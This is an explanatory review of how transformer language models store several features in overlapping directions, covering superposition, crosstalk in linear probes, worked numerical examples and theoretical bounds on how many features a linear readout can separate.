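# Interference between stored items in the linear representations of transformer language models

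## Stored items, directions and linear readouts

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It represents each piece of its input as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. One list often has to hold several separate pieces of information, called *items*, such as the traits of two characters in a story or the last few letters of a sequence. When the model stores two items in overlapping form, retrieving one also retrieves some of the other, and the model may then answer with the wrong trait or letter. This loss of accuracy is called *interference*. Researchers study it mostly with linear algebra, because most of a transformer's computation consists of adding these lists together and multiplying them by matrices.

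### The parts of a transformer

The model first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one in a table of embeddings. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

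Attention layers move information between positions, using several *heads* that work in parallel. A head scores the current position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted average of what those positions contain, and adds a transformed copy of that average to the current position's residual stream. Each head works in a comparatively small part of the space, often 64 or 128 dimensions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate with the attention layers and process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with that token's vector.

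That comparison is an *inner product*: multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results, so that (1, 2) and (3, 4) give 3 + 8 = 11. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives the *cosine* of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for *orthogonal* vectors, those at right angles. A *subspace* is everything one can reach by scaling and adding a few given vectors, as two arrows from one point span a plane. Information with many possible values usually needs a subspace and not just one direction. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, for instance, averaged a model's activations for each of 20 letters, subtracted the overall mean, and obtained a 19-dimensional subspace for letter identity. (Two subspaces have several angles between them, the principal angles, which extend the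 cosine to this case.)

### The linear representation hypothesis

Inner products can be used to read what a model stores only if the model stores it in a suitable form, and the *linear representation hypothesis* is that it does. Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularised the claim in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks represent *features*, properties of the input such as "mentions a cat", as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) that this combines two separate claims.

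*Linear representation* is about writing. Every feature i has a *representation vector* aᵢ, and the activation h is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the value zᵢ of its feature:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

*Linear accessibility* means that every feature also has a *probe vector* bᵢ whose inner product with h gives zᵢ to within a small error. Any estimate of this form is a *linear readout*, whether a researcher's classifier or the model's next layer computes it. Probing relies on linear accessibility, while steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations to change what the model writes, relies on linear representation. Linear accessibility also makes features fast for the network to use, because a neuron begins by taking an inner product with its input and can therefore pick out a linearly accessible feature in a single step.

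Researchers disagree about how widely the hypothesis holds, and partly about what it means. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows for features that are not directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) brings out another ambiguity, which is whether "linear" means only that each feature has a one-dimensional direction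 or also that features add and scale. Calculations of interference require the additive sense, because they treat an activation as a sum with one term per feature.

### Reading one feature and picking up another

Garg and colleagues illustrate the two claims with two features, "cat" and "happy", in a two-dimensional space. Let the representation vector of "cat" be (1, 0) and that of "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. A text about a cat with nothing happy in it produces the activation (1, 0). The obvious way to read "happy" is to take the inner product of this activation with the representation vector of "happy", which gives 0.6, although the true value is 0. The 0.6 is *crosstalk*, the part of a linear readout that comes from features other than the target. In a larger space, every other active feature contributes a term of this kind.

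Better probe vectors remove the interference. The vector (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to the representation vector of "happy" and has an inner product of 1 with that of "cat". Similarly, the vector (0, 1.25) is orthogonal to the representation vector of "cat" and has an inner product of 1 with that of "happy".

| Text | Activation | "cat" along (1, 0) | "happy" along (0.6, 0.8) | "cat" along (1, −0.75) | "happy" along (0, 1.25) |
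|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| happy only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and happy | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| French only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.75 | 1.25 |

Whether a readout is spoiled therefore depends on how much the feature's probe vector overlaps with other features' representation vectors, not on overlap between the representation vectors alone. Correcting the probes no longer removes all the interference in the last row of the table, which adds a feature "French" with the representation vector (0, 1). A probe for "cat" that ignored both "happy" and "French" would have to be orthogonal to the entire plane, and only the zero vector is. With the corrected probes, a plain French text lowers the reading for "cat" to −0.75 and raises the reading for "happy" to 1.25, higher than a happy text does. Garg and colleagues call such contributions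 negative and positive interference, using the word for the crosstalk itself and not just for the harm it does.

### Superposition

*Superposition* is the encoding of more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Three features in two dimensions are a small example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that a single decoder recover every feature to a stated tolerance. Without that condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even if the features could not be recovered from it.

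One reason training stores items in directions that aren't fully orthogonal is that so many neurons share the residual stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream serves a hundred times as many earlier neurons as it has dimensions (Elhage et al., 2021). Geometry also helps, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n.

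The main reason, though, is sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature independently takes the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network writes the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, and a separate ReLU recovers each one. Recovery fails only when both features are active, because they then cancel to zero, so the expected total squared error is 2p². A network that stored one feature perfectly and always reported zero for the other would have an error of p. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. The ReLU is essential here because the best *linear* readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

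Small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes small ReLU networks trained to reconstruct five features of unequal importance from two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

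For a production model the evidence is less direct. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. These auxiliary networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on an average token fewer than 300 were active. This looks like the sparse regime in which superposition is useful, but the figures are partly a product of the method. The training procedure penalises active features, which lowers the count regardless of what the model does, and roughly 65% of the 34 million features never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

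The idea is much older than language models. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson independently described linear associative memories, which add many pairs of patterns into one matrix. Multiplying the matrix by one pattern returns its partner plus a residue from every other pair whose pattern overlaps with it. Paul Smolensky's tensor products (1990) extended the scheme to structured information. A product of two vectors binds a filler such as "Alice" to a role such as "subject", and the scheme sums the bound pairs in one array. Retrieval is exact only if the role vectors are linearly independent. Arora and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found something similar in word embeddings, where the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that trained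 networks learn such codes in a fairly natural setting, and it describes compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) and the distributed codes of neuroscience as closely related.

### Where items share space

Stored items can overlap in the activation of a single token. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the tokens about Bob also carry Alice's trait. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes on the full stops that end the sentences. At the full stops in a character's description, the probes recovered that character's trait almost perfectly and the preceding character's trait with high accuracy. Bogdan and Lindsey call these two representations *slots*, one for the entity being described and one for the entity before it.

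Attention can also make items overlap, even when each item sits at its own position. Gong studied this with the N-back task from psychology. The model sees a string of letters and must report, for each letter, whether it equals the one N places earlier. The entire string stays in the input, but many heads in many layers write averages over earlier positions into the current one, and the letters mix there. The typical error is to answer "match" to a *lure*, a letter that occurred earlier but at the wrong distance. When N was 2, the 15 models in the study answered "match" to a median 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

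A model's weights and embeddings hold the facts it learned in training, regardless of the prompt. Lee and colleagues report that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, one linear map turned the model's representation of a country into that of its capital. One matrix thus serves many country–capital pairs, much as in the matrix memories of the 1970s. The same kind of map failed for companies and their chief executives, pairs that appear together less often in the training data. Crosstalk between stored facts differs from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which further training erodes earlier knowledge. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) makes a similar distinction for items in the prompt, which compete within a single run of the network while its weights stay fixed.

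### A failed probe, a failed readout and a wrong answer

Studies of interference measure errors at different points, and it is easy to take one kind of error for another.

A linear probe can fail even when the model holds the information. When two features share one dimension, a linear probe scores poorly even though a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly. A probe may also fail because it is trained to predict the wrong features. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear code, but probes for "mine" and "yours" later reached 99%.

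A model may make little use of information that a linear probe can read from its activations. Gong trained a linear probe to tell true matches from lures. At N = 2, the probe scored a match above a lure practically every time (a median of 1.00, where chance is 0.5), but the figure for the model's own preference for "match" was 0.63. The probe also correctly classified a median of 95% of the lures that had fooled the model. The information was therefore present in linear form, but the later layers made little use of it. This gap does not show that crosstalk caused the model's errors, since the later layers may take no input from the direction that the probe found. Bogdan and Lindsey found a similar case. They overwrote the activations that carry a character's trait in the slot for the preceding entity, but this hardly changed the model's report of whether anyone in the list had the trait,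 because the model took its answer from the character's own tokens.

Crosstalk does not always make the final answer wrong, because an answer usually depends on which side of a threshold the readout falls. Suppose a model classifies a text as happy whenever the readout along (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 0.5. For the text that is both about a cat and happy, crosstalk raises the readout from 1 to 1.6, and the answer is still right. For the text that is only about a cat, the same 0.6 of crosstalk produces an error. A wrong answer also does not show where in the model the error arose. Gong looked at true matches that the models had missed and trained a classifier on the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. On 41 to 57% of the misses, depending on N, the heads had attended to the right letter but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. On another 27 to 43%, the output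 pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

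## Calculating the crosstalk in a linear readout

Anyone who knows the representation and probe vectors can calculate the crosstalk exactly. Without those vectors, the number of features active at once and the number of dimensions they share are enough for a usable estimate.

### One term for each feature

Let the activation h have d dimensions and carry m features, so that h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ as before. The inner product with a sum equals the sum of the inner products, so the readout of feature i with the probe vector bᵢ splits into one term per feature (the dot stands for the inner product):

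bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ), where the sum runs over every feature j other than i

The first term is the signal, which equals the true value zᵢ if bᵢ · aᵢ = 1. The rest is crosstalk. Each other feature contributes its value on this input times the inner product of the probe with that feature's representation vector. A large inner product therefore adds no crosstalk on inputs where the other feature is inactive. Shi and colleagues add a third term, the inner product of the probe with anything in h that the sum leaves out. In a trained model this residual is probably never zero, since nobody has a complete list of the features.

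The matrix BᵀA contains the responses of all the probes. Its entry in row i and column j, bᵢ · aⱼ, is how strongly the probe for feature i responds to feature j. Multiplying the matrix by the list of feature values gives all m readouts. Perfect probes would produce ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

When "cat" and "happy" are each read along their own representation vector, the rows of the matrix are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). For a text with a "cat" value of 0.3 and a "happy" value of 0.9, the "cat" readout is 0.3 + 0.54 = 0.84 and the "happy" readout is 0.18 + 0.9 = 1.08. The "cat" readout is almost three times the actual "cat" value, and nearly two thirds of it comes from "happy".

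### Signs

Crosstalk can cause a false alarm when it is positive and the feature being read is inactive, or a miss when it is negative and the feature is active. In the other two cases, it distorts the value but pushes it away from the threshold.

When several features are active, the total crosstalk depends on the signs of their contributions. If 20 active features each contribute 0.05 in size and all the contributions are positive, they add up to 1, as much as a real signal. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.05 × √20, or 0.22, in size.

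Garg and colleagues use the unfavourable case in their proof that linear readouts have limited capacity. Suppose that a probe overlaps with 2k representation vectors by more than ε/k each. At least k of these overlaps must share a sign, because there are only two signs, and an input that activates exactly those k features produces crosstalk above ε. Such an input exists, but it may be very rare. If the signs of 20 overlaps are random, all of them agree about once in 524,000 cases. (Features that tend to occur together in text need not behave like random ones.)

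### The typical size for random directions

Suppose the representation vectors are random vectors of length 1 and the probe also has length 1. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that the probe lies along the first one. Its inner product with a random vector aⱼ is then the first coordinate of aⱼ. This coordinate's distribution is symmetric about zero, so its mean is zero. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The inner product therefore has a variance of 1/d and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

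Variances of independent terms add up. If k other features are active, each with the value 1, the crosstalk has a variance of k/d, and

typical crosstalk ≈ √(k/d)

In a residual stream with d = 4,096, a single overlap is typically 1/64, or about 0.016. With 20 active features, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √20/64, or about 0.07. With 400, it is 20/64, or about 0.31. Twenty overlaps of typical size would also add up to 0.31 if they all had the same sign, so it takes twenty times as many features with random signs to produce the same crosstalk. Quadrupling the number of active features doubles the crosstalk, and quadrupling the number of dimensions halves it. Inactive features contribute nothing, so the total number of features, m, affects only how many readouts can go wrong.

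*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the estimate with two refinements. First, if the feature being read is itself active, only k − 1 others can disturb it, which hardly matters unless k is small. Second, and more importantly, the values need not all be 1. Each feature then adds zⱼ²/d to the variance, so one feature with a value of 10 disturbs the readout as much as a hundred features with a value of 1. Vompa reports that values in language models are steeply unequal in this way. A count of active features can therefore be a poor guide to k, and the sum of the squared values is safer.

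The same formula appears in older memory models. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) studies networks that add M symbols, each tagged with its position by a random code, into one vector of N neurons. The ratio of the signal to the standard deviation of the crosstalk was √(N/M), the inverse of √(k/d). For long sequences, this ratio did not depend on the distribution of the code vectors' entries, and it matched simulations of several coding schemes.

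*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) gives a corresponding first estimate of the variance, p/N, for Hopfield networks, which store p patterns in the connections between N units and retrieve one by updating the units repeatedly. This estimate treats the crosstalk terms as too independent. Errors made during retrieval feed back into the noise, so the full theory needs a corrected variance. A single linear readout has no such feedback, but a transformer reads and rewrites the same stream in layer after layer, so the estimate for a linear readout is safest when applied to one readout at one layer.

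Training does not place representation vectors at random, and Vompa calls the connection between this theory and real language models speculative. Still, training cannot make the vectors overlap much less, on average, than random ones do. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for vectors of length 1: the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least m(m − d)/d. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this means a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0153, compared with 0.0156 for random vectors. Training can still affect which features overlap, for instance by placing the large overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

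### From crosstalk to false alarms

A sum of many small independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution, so the standard deviation gives an error rate. Suppose that a feature has the value 0 or 1 and that the model counts it as active when the readout exceeds 0.5. With 400 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 0.5/0.3125 = 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and an inactive feature's readout exceeds it about 5.5% of the time. With 100 active features, the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero and the rate falls to 0.07%. With 20, the rate is about 4 in ten trillion. Values of k in the hundreds are plausible if Templeton and colleagues' count of active features for Claude 3 Sonnet, somewhat under 300, is roughly right.

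Vompa tested the normal approximation on random vectors, with 2 to 24 active features, 64 to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation was close to the observed failure rates where failures were rare. Vompa also proves, without using the approximation, that the chance of crosstalk from k active features exceeding t in the positive direction is at most exp(−dt²/2k). For k = 400 and t = 0.5 this bound is 28%, which is much weaker than the normal estimate.

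Even a 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, because it applies to every inactive feature. Suppose the model has 100,000 features, 400 of them active. The table shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms for this case, calculated with a formula from Frady and colleagues.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms among 99,600 inactive features | Correct detections among 400 active features |
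|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5% | about 5,460 | about 378 |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 21% | about 820 | about 315 |
| 1 | 0.07% | 50% | about 70 | about 200 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only about one detection in fifteen is real. Raising the threshold to 1 makes most detections real, but the readout misses half of the active features. With 20 active features, a threshold of 0.5 would almost never fail.

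### Two ways to choose the probe

These figures assume that each readout projects the activation onto the feature's own representation vector. This is the simplest choice and requires no knowledge of the other features. The alternative is a probe orthogonal to every other feature's representation vector, like the corrected probes for "cat" and "happy".

We construct the corrected probe for "cat" by removing the part of its representation vector, (1, 0), that lies along "happy". The inner product of (1, 0) with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, so that part is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is orthogonal to "happy". The inner product of this vector with (1, 0) is 0.64, and dividing by 0.64 gives the corrected probe (1, −0.75). The same steps for "happy" give (0, 1.25).

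The text with values of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.9 for "happy" has the activation 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 0.72). The corrected probes give 0.84 − 0.54 = 0.3 for "cat" and 1.25 × 0.72 = 0.9 for "happy". Both readings are exact, and would be for any other values, even though the two representation vectors are only 53° apart. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, make the same point about concepts with very similar representations, but stress that exact recovery is guaranteed only without noise. Each corrected probe has a length of 1.25 instead of 1, so it magnifies noise proportionally, and this effect grows as the angle between the vectors shrinks.

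Probes of this kind exist for every feature only if the representation vectors are linearly independent, which limits their number to d. With more than d features, BᵀA has rank at most d, so it cannot be the identity matrix. A probe could still be made orthogonal to the few other features active on a particular input, but it would have to change from input to input, and the readout would no longer be linear.

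Shi and colleagues compare the total squared error of the two readouts, assuming that the m features are uncorrelated and each have variance σ². Reading each feature along its own unit-length vector in d dimensions leaves an error of at least σ²m(m − d)/d, while the best linear readout can reach σ²(m − d). When the vectors are spread as evenly as possible, the best readout's error is smaller by a factor of m/d, which is about 24 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions.

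A small case shows that this gain can come entirely from rescaling. Suppose three vectors of length 1 lie in a plane, 120° apart. If each feature is read along its own direction, its readout responds with 1 to that feature and −1/2 to each of the others, and the total squared error is 1.5σ². The best linear readout responds with 2/3 and −1/3, and its error is σ². All the responses have shrunk by a third, so a threshold lowered by a third would produce exactly the same decisions. The smaller error therefore doesn't help to tell active features from inactive ones. The same holds for any evenly spread arrangement. In less even arrangements, the best readout also changes direction and may separate features better. Frady and colleagues found that the optimal linear readout improved retrieval in their memory networks when the number of code vectors was not much larger than the number of neurons.

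A probe can also be exact for some combinations of features and wrong for others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A linear classifier is trained to detect whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5 on examples that combine features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, then tested on examples that combine features 1 and 3. If the feature directions are 120° apart, the classifier that perfectly fits the training examples uses a probe orthogonal to feature 2, which gives a readout of z₁ − z₃, where z₁ and z₃ are the values of features 1 and 3. The classifier makes no errors on the training pairs because features 1 and 3 are never active together. On the new pair, feature 3 lowers the readout, and the classifier misses three quarters of the cases in which feature 1 exceeds 0.5. High accuracy on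 the training pairs is therefore weak evidence of low crosstalk on a new pair.

### What has to be orthogonal to what

For accurate readouts, each representation vector must be nearly orthogonal to the *probe* vectors of other features, but it need not be nearly orthogonal to their representation vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that readouts can be accurate for every sparse input even if all representation vectors point almost the same way, all probe vectors point almost the same way, and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature's representation vector. For a fixed degree of this distortion, the number of dimensions needed grows at the same rate as with nearly orthogonal features.

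Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ, one per feature, and two extra vectors a\* and b\*, nearly orthogonal to these and to each other. Each feature's representation vector is cᵢ plus a multiple of a\*, and its probe vector is cᵢ plus the same multiple of b\*. Two features in four dimensions, with a multiple of 3, are enough to see how it works:

| | Representation vector | Probe vector |
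|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and so do the two probe vectors. Each feature's probe and representation vectors have a cosine of only 0.1, an angle of about 84°. Yet each probe has an inner product of exactly 1 with its own feature's representation vector and exactly 0 with the other. Both features write to the third coordinate, which neither probe reads, and both probes read the fourth, which neither feature writes to.

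Such arrangements require long vectors. When the readout is exact, bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, so the cosine between a feature's probe and representation vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. In the example both lengths are √10, which gives 0.1. For "cat" they are 1 and 1.25, which gives 0.8. Garg and colleagues prove a general version that allows for small errors. If all the vectors have a length of at most 1 and the permitted error goes to zero, each feature's probe and representation vectors must coincide and different features must be orthogonal. The familiar picture of one direction per feature is therefore correct when lengths are tightly limited. Noise is another reason to doubt that a model would go to the extreme of the example, because both readouts would multiply any noise in the fourth coordinate by three.

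Milder versions of this effect seem likely in trained models. Lu and colleagues found that the raw activations of language models cluster by prompt type and task, and that these clusters dominate the angles between concepts. A component that many activations share can produce high cosines between representations even if the model's readouts don't depend on it, much as the third coordinate does in the example. Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's mean before measuring angles.

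The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders, where the weights that detect features act as probe vectors and the weights that rebuild the activation act as representation vectors. According to Garg and colleagues, researchers have been unsure which set contains the "true" feature directions. Neither set is more correct, because the two have different roles. Comparing only the rebuilding directions with one another gives AᵀA, the matrix of overlaps between representation vectors. This matrix contains the crosstalk only if the model also reads each feature along its representation vector.

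### What a bias and a threshold can remove

A neuron adds a constant, the *bias*, to its inner product before applying ReLU. Because the bias shifts the readout by the same amount on every input, it can cancel the average crosstalk but not the part that varies with the active features.

ReLU removes negative crosstalk on inactive features. If one of the three features at 120° has the value t and the others are inactive, their readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the recovery is exact for any positive t, as Shi and colleagues point out. Removing positive crosstalk requires a negative bias, which also reduces the signal. With 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions, ReLU alone would leave half of the inactive features slightly above zero. A bias of −0.25 leaves about one in 6,000 above zero, but it lowers an active feature's readout from 1 to 0.75 and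 usually erases a feature whose true value is 0.2.

Many models rescale the activation to a fixed length before passing it to each layer. Vompa notes that this changes signal and crosstalk by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. It does change their size relative to a fixed bias. For random directions, rescaling to a length of √d keeps the standard deviation of the crosstalk at about 1 however many features are active, while the signal of a feature with value 1 becomes √(d/k), where k is the number of active features. In 4,096 dimensions, that signal is 14.3 with 20 active features and 3.2 with 400. A bias set to suppress the crosstalk therefore continues to do so as more features become active, but it removes a growing share of the signal.

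A threshold can sort all the features on an input correctly only if every active feature reads higher than every inactive one. Vompa states that this is guaranteed if the largest crosstalk on an inactive feature is smaller than the lowest active value minus the largest crosstalk on an active feature. If crosstalk can reach 0.3 on both active and inactive features, every active feature needs a value above 0.6 to meet this condition. The threshold then correctly identifies which features are active, but it doesn't remove the crosstalk from their values.

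If an input without a feature reads higher than an input with it, no bias or threshold can correct the order. Adding a constant preserves the order, and an activation function that never decreases can't reverse it. Garg and colleagues use this fact to show that adding a bias and such a function to a linear readout hardly changes how many features it can separate. The example of "cat", "happy" and "French" contains such a case. An empty text, a cat text, a French text and a French text about a cat have the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the corners of a square. A happy text has the activation (0.6, 0.8), which lies inside the square. For any probe, the inner product is at least as large at one of the corners as at any point inside the square, so at least one text that isn't happy reads at least as high as the happy one.

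A more elaborate decoder could sometimes still help, because the five activations in this example are all different. But when all three features at 120° are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that text from one with none of the three features.

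## How many features a linear readout can separate

When k features are active in d dimensions, the estimated crosstalk is √(k/d). Conversely, capacity bounds give the number of dimensions a model needs to keep crosstalk within a set limit. That number depends heavily on whether the limit must hold for every possible input or only for nearly all of them.

### The exact question

Suppose a model has m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them active on any one input. Garg and colleagues ask how small the dimension d can be if linear probes must read each feature to within an error ε. They allow any choice of representation and probe vectors, but the same vectors must be used for all inputs. The error must stay within ε for all m features, including inactive ones, and for every combination of k active features. With a million features and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ combinations.

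If each feature has the value 0 or 1, an error below 0.5 means that a threshold at 0.5 sorts every feature correctly.

### Nonlinear decoding

A nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho established this compressed sensing result around 2006. Many lists of feature values can produce the same activation, and the standard decoder, *basis pursuit*, returns the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

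For example, the features "cat", "happy" and "French" could have the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). A happy text then has the activation (0.6, 0.8), which could also come from a "cat" value of 0.6 and a "French" value of 0.8. Those values add up to 1.4, while "happy" alone has a value of 1, so basis pursuit correctly returns "happy". It exactly recovers the feature values of every text with one active feature, which no linear readout can do for three features in two dimensions. It can fail when two features are active. A French text about a cat has the activation (1, 1), and its true values add up to 2. A "happy" value of 1.25 and a "cat" value of 0.25 produce the same activation but add up to only 1.5, so basis pursuit incorrectly returns "happy" and "cat".

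Such failures disappear with enough dimensions. The usual guarantee requires the representation vectors to have the *restricted isometry property*, which means that turning a list of feature values into an activation roughly preserves the list's Euclidean length whenever at most 2k values are non-zero. The limit is 2k because two lists with k non-zero values each can differ in up to 2k places. If no such difference is mapped to zero, no two of these lists produce the same activation. Random vectors very probably have this property once d reaches the order of k log(m/k). Wide angles between pairs of vectors don't ensure it, as Shi and colleagues point out, since the three vectors at 120° add up to zero.

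### Linear decoding of every input

Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions a linear readout needs grows roughly as k². On the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary. Both bounds omit constants that depend on ε.

The proof of the upper bound limits how much any two features can overlap. Suppose each feature uses one unit vector for both writing and reading, and any two of these vectors overlap by less than μ. A readout picks up at most k crosstalk terms, each smaller than μ, so its error is less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε.

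It remains to fit m such vectors into d dimensions. Garg and colleagues fill them with random entries of +1/√d and −1/√d, which makes the inner product of two vectors an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the inner product exceeds μ in size with a probability of at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds its budget is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for d gives

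d = (2/μ²) × (2 ln m + ln(1/δ)), with μ = ε/k

where ln is the natural logarithm. The factor k² appears because the permitted overlap shrinks as 1/k while random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d.

The lower bound must cover every choice of vectors, even when all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction. Garg and colleagues therefore work with BᵀA, the matrix of probe responses, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries within ε of 1. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that if an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than η in magnitude, its rank is at least a constant times log n / (η² log(1/η)).

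A single entry that is too large proves little, because the total crosstalk may still be small. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's bound, with η = ε/k, to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, which is about 12,300 features when m is one million and k = 20. If d is too small, every such group contains two features that interfere, meaning the probe for one responds to the other by more than ε/k.

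We can draw a line between every two features that interfere. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, gives the smallest number of lines for which every group of this size has a line inside it. At that minimum, each feature has an average of 4k lines, or 80 in the example. Each line is shared by two features and stands for at least one excessive response, so some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k = 40 other features. At least 20 of those responses share a sign and can together push the crosstalk above ε. This contradicts the error limit, so d cannot be that small.

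Alon's bound contains an unspecified constant, so the result gives a growth rate but not the number of dimensions for a particular model. The result also holds only if ε exceeds √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 0.2 in the example.

The same growth rate applies if features are either present or absent and each readout only has to land on the correct side of a threshold. Scale each probe so that it responds with 1 to its own feature. The threshold must then be below 1, or the probe would miss its feature when nothing else is active. The earlier argument with lines shows that some probe responds to k other features by about 1/k each, all with the same sign. If these responses are positive, they add up to a false alarm, and if they are negative, they cancel the signal and cause a miss. This holds even if each feature has its own threshold, so a bias and a nondecreasing activation function cannot improve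 the growth rate either.

### Decoding a typical input

The inputs that make linear decoding require so many dimensions may almost never occur in practice. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) had already distinguished between worst-case and high-probability decoding for memories that add up random code vectors. In its analysis, the dimension grows as s² if one codebook must decode every set of s items. If the codebook only has to decode any one set with high probability, a dimension that grows as s log m is enough, where m is the number of code vectors.

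Vompa proves a similar guarantee for features under the following assumptions. The representation vectors are unit vectors with independent random directions, and each feature's probe is its own representation vector. The set of active features is fixed in advance. Their values lie between −1 and 1 and may depend on one another in any way, but not on the directions. Any noise in the activation is independent of the directions and values, and its entries are independent, with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

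Vompa reserves a fraction α of the error limit for noise and the rest for crosstalk. If

d ≥ 2k / ((1 − α)²ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

then crosstalk stays within its share on all m readouts at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Without noise, the result follows from Vompa's bound on the crosstalk in a single readout. Counting both directions and all m readouts, the probability of any failure is at most 2m exp(−dε²/2k). Setting this equal to δ and solving for d gives the formula with α = 0. The noise has a separate condition: its size may be at most a constant times αε/√ln(2m/δ), so the tolerable noise falls slowly as the number of features grows.

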